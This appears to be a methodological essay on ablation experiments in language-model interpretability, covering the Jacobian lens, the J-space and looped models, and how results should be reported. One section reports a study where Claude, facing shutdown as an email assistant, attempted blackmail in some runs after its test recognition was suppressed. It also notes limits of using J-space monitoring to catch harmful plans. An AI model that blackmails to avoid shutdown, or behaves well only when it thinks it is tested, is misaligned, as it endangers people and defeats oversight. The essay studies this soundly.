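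Swapping only in loop 4 succeeded in 25% of trials, but the failures here had a different cause. Loop 4 is the last loop, so no later loop could rebuild the concept. The original answer was already in first place when the loop began, and the swap raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. A researcher who looked only at the final answers couldn't tell whether the model had undone the edit or the edit had come too late.

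Ouro seems to rebuild concepts as part of its normal operation. For a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, the lens readings include "Italy" in loops 2, 3 and 4. Yet Wang and Reid found that the average linear map from loop 2 to loop 3 doesn't carry "Italy" across. They infer that each loop turns its results into something close to output tokens, and that the next loop recomputes the concept.

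In Huginn, the repair comes from the prompt instead. The model runs a four-layer block repeatedly, 16 times in Wang and Reid's study, and feeds the encoded prompt back in on every pass. When Wang and Reid cut off that input partway through, the correct answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 in a single pass and soon reached about 40,000, no better than chance. When they instead replaced the input with one for a different question, the final answer changed to match in all 30 tests. A concept can therefore be readable on every pass only because the model keeps recomputing it from the prompt. To test whether this explains why deleting a concept has no effect in such a model, a researcher can also block the input that restores it.

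The study tested only one looped model of each kind, although a version of Ouro trained further for reasoning gave similar results. It didn't measure how often ordinary transformers, which have no loops, rebuild a deleted concept. Attention still gives their later layers repeated access to earlier tokens, and Anthropic's experiment on naming a chosen item indicates that Claude's later layers can write a concept back into the lens directions.

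### Do automatic tasks bypass the J-space?

Anthropic's researchers rely on null results for one of their main claims, that models need the J-space for reporting and flexible reasoning but not for more automatic processing. They tested this with eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the "Spanish" and "French" lens components at the tokens of the question that followed.

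| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch languages? (A French sentence has been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

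Across the eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question followed the swap on essentially every trial, while performance on the last two tasks was "largely unmoved". In the line-length experiment described earlier, which used 11 passages, swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the model's reports but not its line breaks.

There is a good argument that these null results aren't just failures of the method. The same swap worked on the other tasks, so the lens vectors must affect the model and the edit must be strong enough to change an answer. In the language experiment, the language's name also appeared in the lens readings about as often in every task, so the swap had something to act on even where it changed nothing. These results are therefore much more informative than a null result with no successful comparison.

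The researchers say the model uses the passage's language in every task, including continuing the text, but uses it through the J-space only in some. A second copy of that information could still explain the result for language. The swap covered only the question and left the passage unchanged, so the model can attend directly to the Spanish words when it continues the text. This fits the claim that continuation doesn't need the language's name at the question. A stricter test would swap the language in the passage too, and the result doesn't show that continuation would still work then.

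The question about switching languages has a further problem, which is that a passage with both Spanish and French may activate both of the components being swapped. Both languages would still be present after the swap, so "Yes" would still be the right answer even if the model relied entirely on these components. A better test would leave only one language in the lens components, for example by deleting "French" and keeping "Spanish". If the model still detected the French sentence, it would have to be using something other than these components.

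The line-length experiment avoids the problem of an unedited passage because the researchers made the swap at every token position. But number tokens were almost absent from the lens readings during continuation. If the components for "forty-six" and "sixty-five" are both close to zero, swapping them barely changes the activation. The successful swaps in the reporting task show that the edit works when the components are large, which they aren't here. The null result therefore adds little to what the readings already showed. A more informative test would add a fixed amount of "sixty-five" during continuation and check whether the line break moves.

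When a Jacobian lens doesn't find a concept, the model may still hold it. Wang and Reid argue that the lens can't distinguish a concept the model doesn't hold from one it holds but isn't using, because the lens measures effects on output. This seems too strong, since the lens averages those effects over many texts and so can detect a concept that isn't affecting the current output. For example, it found "orange" while Claude, told to concentrate on citrus fruits, copied a sentence about a painting. But if the model represents line length in a way that affects only line breaks, the lens could easily miss it, because that representation does little to make the model produce a number.

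### How small an effect could these tests detect?

Even with a perfect edit, eight passages can't rule out a fairly large effect. If a swap changes the continuation in a fraction p of all similar passages, the chance of seeing no change in n independent passages is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Passages tested, with no changes | Highest rate consistent with the result |
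|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If none of the eight continuations changed language, the true rate could still be as high as 31%. With no changes in 11 line breaks, the upper limit is 24%. "Largely unmoved" also leaves room for an occasional change, and one change in eight passages would raise the upper limit to 47%. These figures assume the passages are a random sample. If the researchers chose them by hand, the rate for other passages is more uncertain.

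If all eight reports changed, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 69% for reporting, above the 31% upper bound for continuation. This supports the conclusion that the swap affects reporting more than continuation, but eight passages are too few to show that it has no effect on continuation.

More passages would help, and so would a more sensitive measurement. The swap might raise the probability of a French next word from 0.01% to 1% while the model continues in Spanish every time. Counting the passages that change language would not detect this hundredfold increase, but measuring the probabilities would, perhaps with only eight passages.

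### When "automatic" means "survived the ablation"

The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space also depends on what counts as automatic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that independence from the J-space could serve as an operational definition of automaticity. That is legitimate, but it makes the claim true by definition. If the language swap had changed how the model continued the passage, continuation would have counted as a flexible task, and the claim would still hold.

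The definition also depends on which ablation the researcher chooses. Anthropic's researchers wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. Then they deleted the lens vector for the implied concept, either early or late in the range of layers where the lens readings are meaningful.

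After the early deletion, the model could still name the implied concept about as well as before when asked to. But when told to avoid the concept, it named it about five times as often as before. The late deletion made the model less likely to name the concept under either instruction. These results cover 63 items on which the model could originally follow both instructions.

If we looked only at the early deletion, we would classify naming a concept as automatic, even though verbal report is the study's leading example of a task that needs the J-space. If we looked only at the late deletion, we would classify it as needing the J-space. The early result also shows that a single null result can mislead. A researcher who tested only naming would have concluded that the early vector did nothing, when the model was using it to avoid saying the word.

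To make the claim testable, researchers would have to classify tasks by some other measure before running the ablation. For example, they could test whether the model can still do a task while internally solving an arithmetic problem. If the tasks that survive this distraction also survive the ablation, the two measures support each other. If they don't, that is evidence against the claim. The study makes some predictions of this kind by choosing tasks that people seem to do without deliberate focus, such as continuing a text. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space.

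### Searching for the most damaging ablation

Most ablation experiments test one deletion, or a few. A stricter approach is to search for the deletion that does the most damage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to divide a model's weights, instead of its activations, into parts. The method expresses each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. For any input, it tries to identify the few pieces the model needs.

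If the rest are irrelevant, removing any combination of them, wholly or partly, should leave the output almost unchanged. This is a much stricter test than removing them all at once, because their effects could cancel out. For example, 100 supposedly irrelevant pieces might include 50 that each raise the score for "Soccer" by 0.1 and 50 that each lower it by 0.1.

| Ablation | Change in the "Soccer" score |
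|---|---|
| Remove all 100 pieces | 0 |
| Remove a random fraction of each piece | Typically about 0.3 up or down |
| Remove only the 50 pieces that raise the score | −5 |

Removing all the pieces at once changes nothing, and removing them at random makes them seem unimportant. Only the targeted removal shows how much they can affect the output. An earlier version of the method used random partial ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues replace these with adversarial ones, which the training process chooses to damage the output as much as possible.

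The requirement also accounts for duplicate copies of a signal. If two pieces can each supply the soccer signal, the method can't label both irrelevant, because removing them together would change the answer. The same applies to a piece in a later layer that rebuilds the signal, since the search can remove it along with the original if the method has labelled both irrelevant.

So far, Bushnaq and colleagues have applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The search is also approximate, so a damaging combination may exist even if the search doesn't find one.

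Researchers could use the same idea to test whether continuing a Spanish passage depends on the lens vectors for languages. They would search for how much of each language vector to delete, at each layer and token position, to make the correct continuation as unlikely as possible, instead of making one swap. They would have to restrict the search to the vectors for language names, because the lens vectors together can span the whole residual stream, so a search that could delete any of them could delete anything. They would also need to run an equally thorough search over unrelated vectors with similar strength in the activations, because a thorough search might break the model without removing anything related to language. If the language search did no more damage than the unrelated one on passages that neither search had used, that would be much stronger evidence that continuation doesn't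 need the language vectors.

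## How should an ablation result and its limits be reported?

Researchers can describe the same ablation in many ways, from "this score fell" to "the model lost its ability to reason". The broadest ablation in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is a useful example, because Anthropic's researchers, the company's public summary and outside scientists have described it differently.

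At each token position, the researchers found the ten Jacobian-lens (J-lens) vectors with the strongest readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and projected them out across a band of layers. They kept the vector for any token among the ten most likely next tokens in a run without ablation, since removing it could stop the model from giving an answer it had already worked out. The ablation had three strengths (light, medium and heavy), which differed in the layers they covered. The researchers scored the model on fourteen tasks.

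Even under heavy ablation, scores barely changed for classifying sentiment, judging grammar, picking the odd one out, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Scores on other tasks, including translation, summaries, analogies, simple ciphers, sonnets and open-ended trivia questions, fell well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Accuracy on two-step questions, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", fell from nearly perfect to near zero.

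### Four claims of increasing strength

| Claim | Extra evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Deleting these components lowered this score | A comparison with an undisturbed run, on enough items to rule out chance |
| The representation they approximate contributes to the task | Equally large deletions of unrelated content that do less harm, a second approximation with a similar effect, or a swap that changes the answer in the predicted way |
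| The concept is necessary for the task | New probes that can't find the concept after the deletion, failure on nearly every item, and signs that the model isn't simply too damaged to answer |
| The model has lost a faculty, such as reasoning | Failure on varied tasks that need the faculty, however the model has to answer, and success on equally hard tasks that don't need it |

Each claim also needs the evidence listed for the weaker ones.

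The study has good evidence that J-lens directions contribute to two-step reasoning, but the best of it comes from swaps. When the researchers swapped the "spider" and "ant" components, the model answered 6 instead of 8. General damage could easily make a model get the spider question wrong, but would be unlikely to produce the number of legs an ant has.

Whether an ablation supports a claim of necessity depends partly on how far performance falls. If a deletion lowers accuracy from 95% to 60%, the remaining correct answers could come from a part of the concept that survived, or from a process that never used the concept. If accuracy falls to zero, an incomplete deletion matters much less, because whatever survived wasn't enough to produce correct answers. The main worry is then that the deletion also removed something else.

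The claim that the model lost the ability to reason is too strong. In the same study, the ablation did much less harm on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers suggest that the written steps held intermediate results. A claim about lost reasoning should therefore cover only reasoning without written working.

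The format of the answers could also explain part of the pattern. In most of the tasks where performance held up, the model chose from a few options or copied words from a passage, whereas in most of those where it dropped, the model had to produce the answer itself. Multiple-choice questions and open-ended trivia both test knowledge, yet only the trivia score fell sharply. That fits poorly with the study's description of one-step factual recall as independent of the J-space, although some trivia questions may need more than one step. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the same questions in both formats. The GSM8K result suggests that format isn't the whole explanation, because performance dropped less when the model had to write more.

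### A form for reporting an ablation

The form below lists what a reader needs in order to judge an ablation, filled in for the one just described.

| Item | J-space ablation |
|---|---|
| Components deleted | The activation's components along the ten J-lens vectors with the strongest readings, except those for likely next tokens |
| Location | Residual stream of Claude Sonnet 4.5, at every token position, in one of three bands of layers |
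| How researchers learned the approximation | They averaged the effect of small activation changes on present and later outputs, over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens |
| Measured fidelity | Sixteen lens vectors captured 6–7% of the variance in separately estimated concept vectors, but most of their effect on naming |
| Information a new probe could decode afterwards | The study reports no such test |
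| Range of strengths | Three bands of layers, with ten vectors each time |
| Second approximation | Template vectors worked about as well for reading and swapping single-token concepts, but the study reports no ablation of them |
| Controls | Random directions at medium strength, scored on two-step questions and ordinary text |
| Effect | Two-step accuracy fell from nearly perfect to near zero under heavy ablation, while several classification scores barely changed |
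| Uncertainty | There were 50 two-step questions, so even a score of 0 would be consistent with a true accuracy of up to 6% |
| Claim supported | These directions contribute to two-step answers that the model gives without written working |
| Claims not supported | The ablation removed the whole J-space; the surviving tasks don't use it; the model can't reason |

The entry for location should state how the layers are numbered. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, write that in the experiment on naming or avoiding an implied country, the researchers deleted the country's vector at layers 9–13 or 18–22. The original study numbers the same layers 38–54 and 75–92. Both are right, because the researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so sample 9 (counting from 0) becomes 38. Anyone who took "layer 9" to mean the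 model's ninth layer would repeat the experiment at the wrong layers.

The form should also list the settings that researchers tried and rejected. Fourteen tasks at three strengths make 42 comparisons, and about two would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if no effect were real. Chance can't explain a fall from nearly perfect to near zero, but it could easily explain a small change in one task at one strength.

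### Probing for what the deletion left behind

A probe trained before the ablation can miss a concept that survives it, so researchers need to train a new probe on activations from the ablated model, including those from layers after the last edited one.

For the spider question, they could write many prompts that imply a spider, an ant or another animal without naming it. They would run the ablated model on these prompts and train one linear and one non-linear classifier to identify the animal. The same classifiers trained on the undisturbed model would give an upper reference point, and classifiers trained on shuffled labels a lower one.

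| | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| New probe finds the animal | The deletion was incomplete | The model has the concept but can't use it, or the deletion damaged something else |
| New probe doesn't find it | The model can answer without the concept, or has it in a form or place the probe missed | The result fits the claim that the concept is necessary |

A probe could also succeed by learning that "webs" goes with spiders, even if the model never identified the animal, so the test prompts should use clues that didn't appear in the probe's training. Anthropic's researchers also varied the clues when they estimated directions for hidden steps.

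The missing probe result affects how we should read one of the study's conclusions. The researchers looked at passages of ordinary text where the ablation changed the model's prediction. In one, the original prediction depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. After the ablation, the model gave a plausible continuation that didn't reflect the nationality. They conclude that the ablated model "loses its ability to assemble abstract characterizations of context". But the model may still have worked out the nationality and been unable to use it. A new probe for nationality could help show whether the model had still worked it out.

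### Testing several strengths and a second approximation

A deletion can be too weak to affect a task or strong enough to break the model, so a result at one strength is hard to interpret. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers deleted the ten strongest lens directions in the first third of the workspace layers while asking models to describe their experiences. The workspace layers are the middle part of the model, where lens readings are meaningful. In Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Claude Opus, the descriptions became flat and mechanical but stayed coherent. In Haiku 4.5, the text became incoherent before its tone changed. Deleting more directions, or deleting them in later layers, tended to make the larger models incoherent too.

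In the larger models, there was therefore a strength that changed the tone without breaking the text. Haiku doesn't seem to have had one, so its result doesn't support any conclusion about tone. Researchers who report only the strength that worked leave out how narrow the range of usable strengths was.

Repeating an ablation with a second approximation shows how much the result depends on the choice of approximation. The study compares the J-lens with two older methods. The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to earlier activations, and the tuned lens is trained to predict the final output from them. Deleting a hidden step's J-lens vector changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as deleting the vector either older method gave for that step. The measured importance of one concept, in one model and on one task, can therefore differ by about a factor of two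 between approximations.

A larger effect doesn't necessarily mean a better approximation, since removing a direction that also carries unrelated information could do more damage. The swaps are more helpful here because J-lens swaps also produced the predicted new answer more often, which is hard to explain by damage alone.

Comparing two approximations is most informative when they are unlikely to share errors. Several recipes for computing the Jacobian lens gave similar results, but they all use the same basic method. A template vector differs more because it comes from average activations instead of gradients. However, both methods identify a direction that predicts a word the model is about to produce, so both could miss a form of the concept that the model uses for something other than producing words.

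The study comes closer to an independent check in its work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 is an email assistant that learns of an executive's affair and the executive's plan to shut the model down. When the researchers deleted the lens vectors for 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the share of runs in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%. In a separate experiment, they suppressed a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed to detect fabricated content, and the number of runs in which the model called the situation a test fell from 28 to 10 out of 50.

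The agreement between the two methods makes it more likely that both found something the model uses to recognise a test. The methods weren't fully independent, because the researchers used the Jacobian lens to interpret the autoencoder feature. Deleting the lens vectors also raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, but the researchers report no blackmail rate for the autoencoder experiment, so it doesn't confirm that effect.

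### Choosing controls that could produce the same effect

Random directions, like random autoencoder features, can be a weak control because deleting them removes very little. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, ten random directions contain on average about 0.2% of a vector's squared length. The ten directions with the strongest readings will usually contain much more. A report should therefore give the size of both deletions.

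For the descriptions of experience, the researchers used stricter controls. They weakened activations along other kinds of direction, including autoencoder features and the model's own activations on unrelated text, and made each change the same size as the J-space ablation at the same layer and token. These controls left the amount of experiential language close to normal, so the size of the edit can't explain the effect.

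Running the same deletion on a second model can also help. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted its work and asked for one. This made the model more honest on two tests that never asked for a reflection. They then deleted lens vectors for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" in both the trained and original models. Test scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means more dishonest.

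| Test | Original model, before and after deletion | Trained model, before and after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting to a fabricated software bug | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.07 → 0.22 |
| Refusing and disclosing a hidden agenda | 0.38 → 0.48 | 0.05 → 0.23 |

On the software test, training lowered the score by 0.18 and the deletion restored 0.15 of that. The deletion didn't change the original model's score, so it seems to have removed something that training added.

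For hidden agendas, training lowered the score by 0.33 and the deletion raised it by 0.18, reversing a little over half of the improvement. The same deletion also raised the original model's score by 0.10, which weakens the result. If that effect is equally large in both models, only 0.08 of the 0.18 is specific to the training, or about a quarter of the improvement. The researchers say the deletion reversed part of the gain, and suggest that the rest depends on other words or on changes the lens doesn't capture.

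### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists have a similar problem when they infer what a part of the brain does from what patients can't do after it is damaged. If damage impairs one task and spares another, they call the result a single dissociation. One task may just be more sensitive to any kind of damage, so a single dissociation doesn't show that the two tasks use different mechanisms.

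Suppose a model has 100 units of some general capacity. Two-step reasoning needs 80 of them and classification needs 50. An ablation that reduces the capacity to 70 will prevent two-step reasoning but not classification, although both tasks depend on the same capacity.

A double dissociation is much harder to explain as a loss of general capacity. It requires a second lesion with the opposite effect, which in this example would stop classification but spare reasoning. Any general loss large enough to stop classification would also stop reasoning. Even with a double dissociation, the two tasks may share many steps and differ in only a few.

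The copying experiments by Feucht, Todd and colleagues come close to a double dissociation. Ablating concept induction heads harmed translation but not verbatim copying, and ablating token induction heads did the reverse. Anthropic found a similar pattern when a model had to name or avoid an implied country. Deleting the country's lens vector in early layers impaired only avoiding, while deleting it in late layers impaired only naming, which is good evidence that the vector has different roles at different depths.

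The broad J-space ablation, by contrast, is a single dissociation. To make it a double one, researchers could delete equally active features that lie mostly outside the J-space, such as features for grammar. If the model then failed at judging grammar but could still do two-step reasoning, a general loss of capacity couldn't explain both results.

Haiku 4.5's scores could provide a partial substitute. If the ablation only made Sonnet weaker in general, its scores should resemble those of some weaker model. The ablated Sonnet did worse than Haiku on two-step questions. If it still did better than Haiku on multiple-choice questions, a single scale of ability couldn't explain both results. Tasks on which Haiku and the unablated Sonnet score equally well aren't useful for this comparison.

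Dehaene and Naccache describe a promising test that keeps the format constant. The model sees sequences in which the first word determines the last, such as "violin" and "river", with a varying number of words between them. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired completion across longer gaps but not when the words were adjacent. But the task may also be harder with longer gaps, so researchers would need to show that an equally large control deletion doesn't have the same effect.

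### Different descriptions of the same result

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the study for the public. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, with Jean-Pierre Changeux, developed the theory behind the study. The theory proposes that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once.

| Source | Description of the deletion | Description of the effect |
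|---|---|---|
| The study's account of its method | The ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, in a band of layers | Scores on fourteen tasks |
| Anthropic's public summary | "prevented Claude from using its J-space" | Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" |
| Dehaene and Naccache | "a massive ablation of all its top J-space representations" | Tasks that need flexible reasoning "are selectively impaired" |

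The ablation removed only ten of the roughly 25 lens vectors active at a time, and it spared those for likely next words. "Prevented" therefore overstates the result, because it implies that none of the J-space was left for Claude to use. The public summary also says the researchers tried "deleting the J-space entirely". Taken literally, that could erase the whole activation, because the lens vectors together can span the residual stream. The same sentence then accurately says that they removed the J-space's "most active contents".

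Anthropic adds that whatever Claude can still do is "what the rest of the network handles on its own". This doesn't follow, because the surviving tasks could use lens vectors that the ablation left in place. Later in the summary, the company describes the losses more precisely, saying that multi-step reasoning fell to near zero and that summaries and rhyming poetry became worse than a much smaller model's.

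Dehaene and Naccache stay closer to the evidence by writing about impaired tasks instead of lost functions, though their word "selectively" still needs support from matched controls and tasks of equal difficulty. They overstate the result of the language swap when they write that swapping "Spanish" for "French" had no effect on the model's ability to continue a Spanish passage. Anthropic calls this ability "completely unaffected". The study uses similar language in places, but its summary of all eight passages uses the weaker phrase "largely unmoved".

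In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda uses "J-space" for the space built from lens vectors and "cognitive space" for the model's actual space, which the J-space may usefully approximate. With these separate terms, a researcher can say that an ablation deleted part of the J-space without implying that it deleted the same part of the cognitive space.

### Rewriting three sentences

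| Original wording | More accurate version |
|---|---|
| Claude "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions" | Under heavy ablation of its strongest J-lens directions, Claude still classified text well but failed nearly all two-step questions it had to answer immediately. |
| The model "loses its ability to assemble abstract characterizations of context" | In the examples we examined, the ablated model's predictions no longer fitted the specific topic or setting of the passage. |
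| "the model now did threaten blackmail some of the time" | Deleting 28 directions related to evaluation raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. |

The first two originals claim too much. The new versions describe what the model did and leave open whether it lost a general ability.

The third is needlessly weak, because Anthropic could have stated the effect of the deletion itself without hedging. If the deletion had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts occurring in the ablated runs would have been about 1 in 10,000. An approximate 95% interval for the rate after the deletion is 4–12%, although the runs used only six prompts, so the rate in other scenarios is less certain. Anthropic also says that Claude's earlier good behaviour "may have been driven in part" by knowing it was in a test. "May" is appropriate there, because the study doesn't describe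 a matched deletion of 28 unrelated directions in this scenario.

The researchers report that Claude still refused to blackmail anyone in most of the ablated runs, and often gave ethical reasons. They conclude that recognising a test was only one cause of its good behaviour.

### Do long caveats bury useful findings?

Caveats should be short and specific, but keeping them short doesn't justify a stronger claim. A long list of caveats can make a strong result look weak, and readers may skip it. General warnings such as "the method is imperfect" leave readers unsure which conclusion to doubt. Hedging every sentence equally also makes it hard to distinguish a well-supported effect from a guess.

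Researchers can often state the limit in the claim itself. The first rewritten sentence in the table names the tasks, so it needs no separate warning about the word "functions". At 24 words, it is four words longer than Anthropic's full original. The reporting form can go in an appendix, where readers who want to repeat or challenge the experiment will look for it.

A caveat should also go next to the result it affects. Incomplete removal is a serious problem for the claim that classification doesn't need the J-space, but a minor one for the finding that two-step accuracy fell to near zero. Unintended damage is a serious problem for the accuracy finding, but a minor one for the classification claim. If both caveats are in a general section on limitations, readers have to work out which result each one affects.

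The extra tests take time, but researchers need them only for stronger claims. A researcher can report that deleting certain directions lowered a score without a new probe or a double dissociation, but needs at least the probe to say that the model has lost the concept.

Some caveats belong in the main text because they affect how people will use the result. Anthropic's researchers explicitly decline to claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. They warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it, and that a plan whose main idea has no single-token name might not show up clearly. A safety team that reads only that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" when the J-space was removed could easily conclude that any complicated harmful plan must pass through the J-space, and that reading it would be enough to catch such plans.
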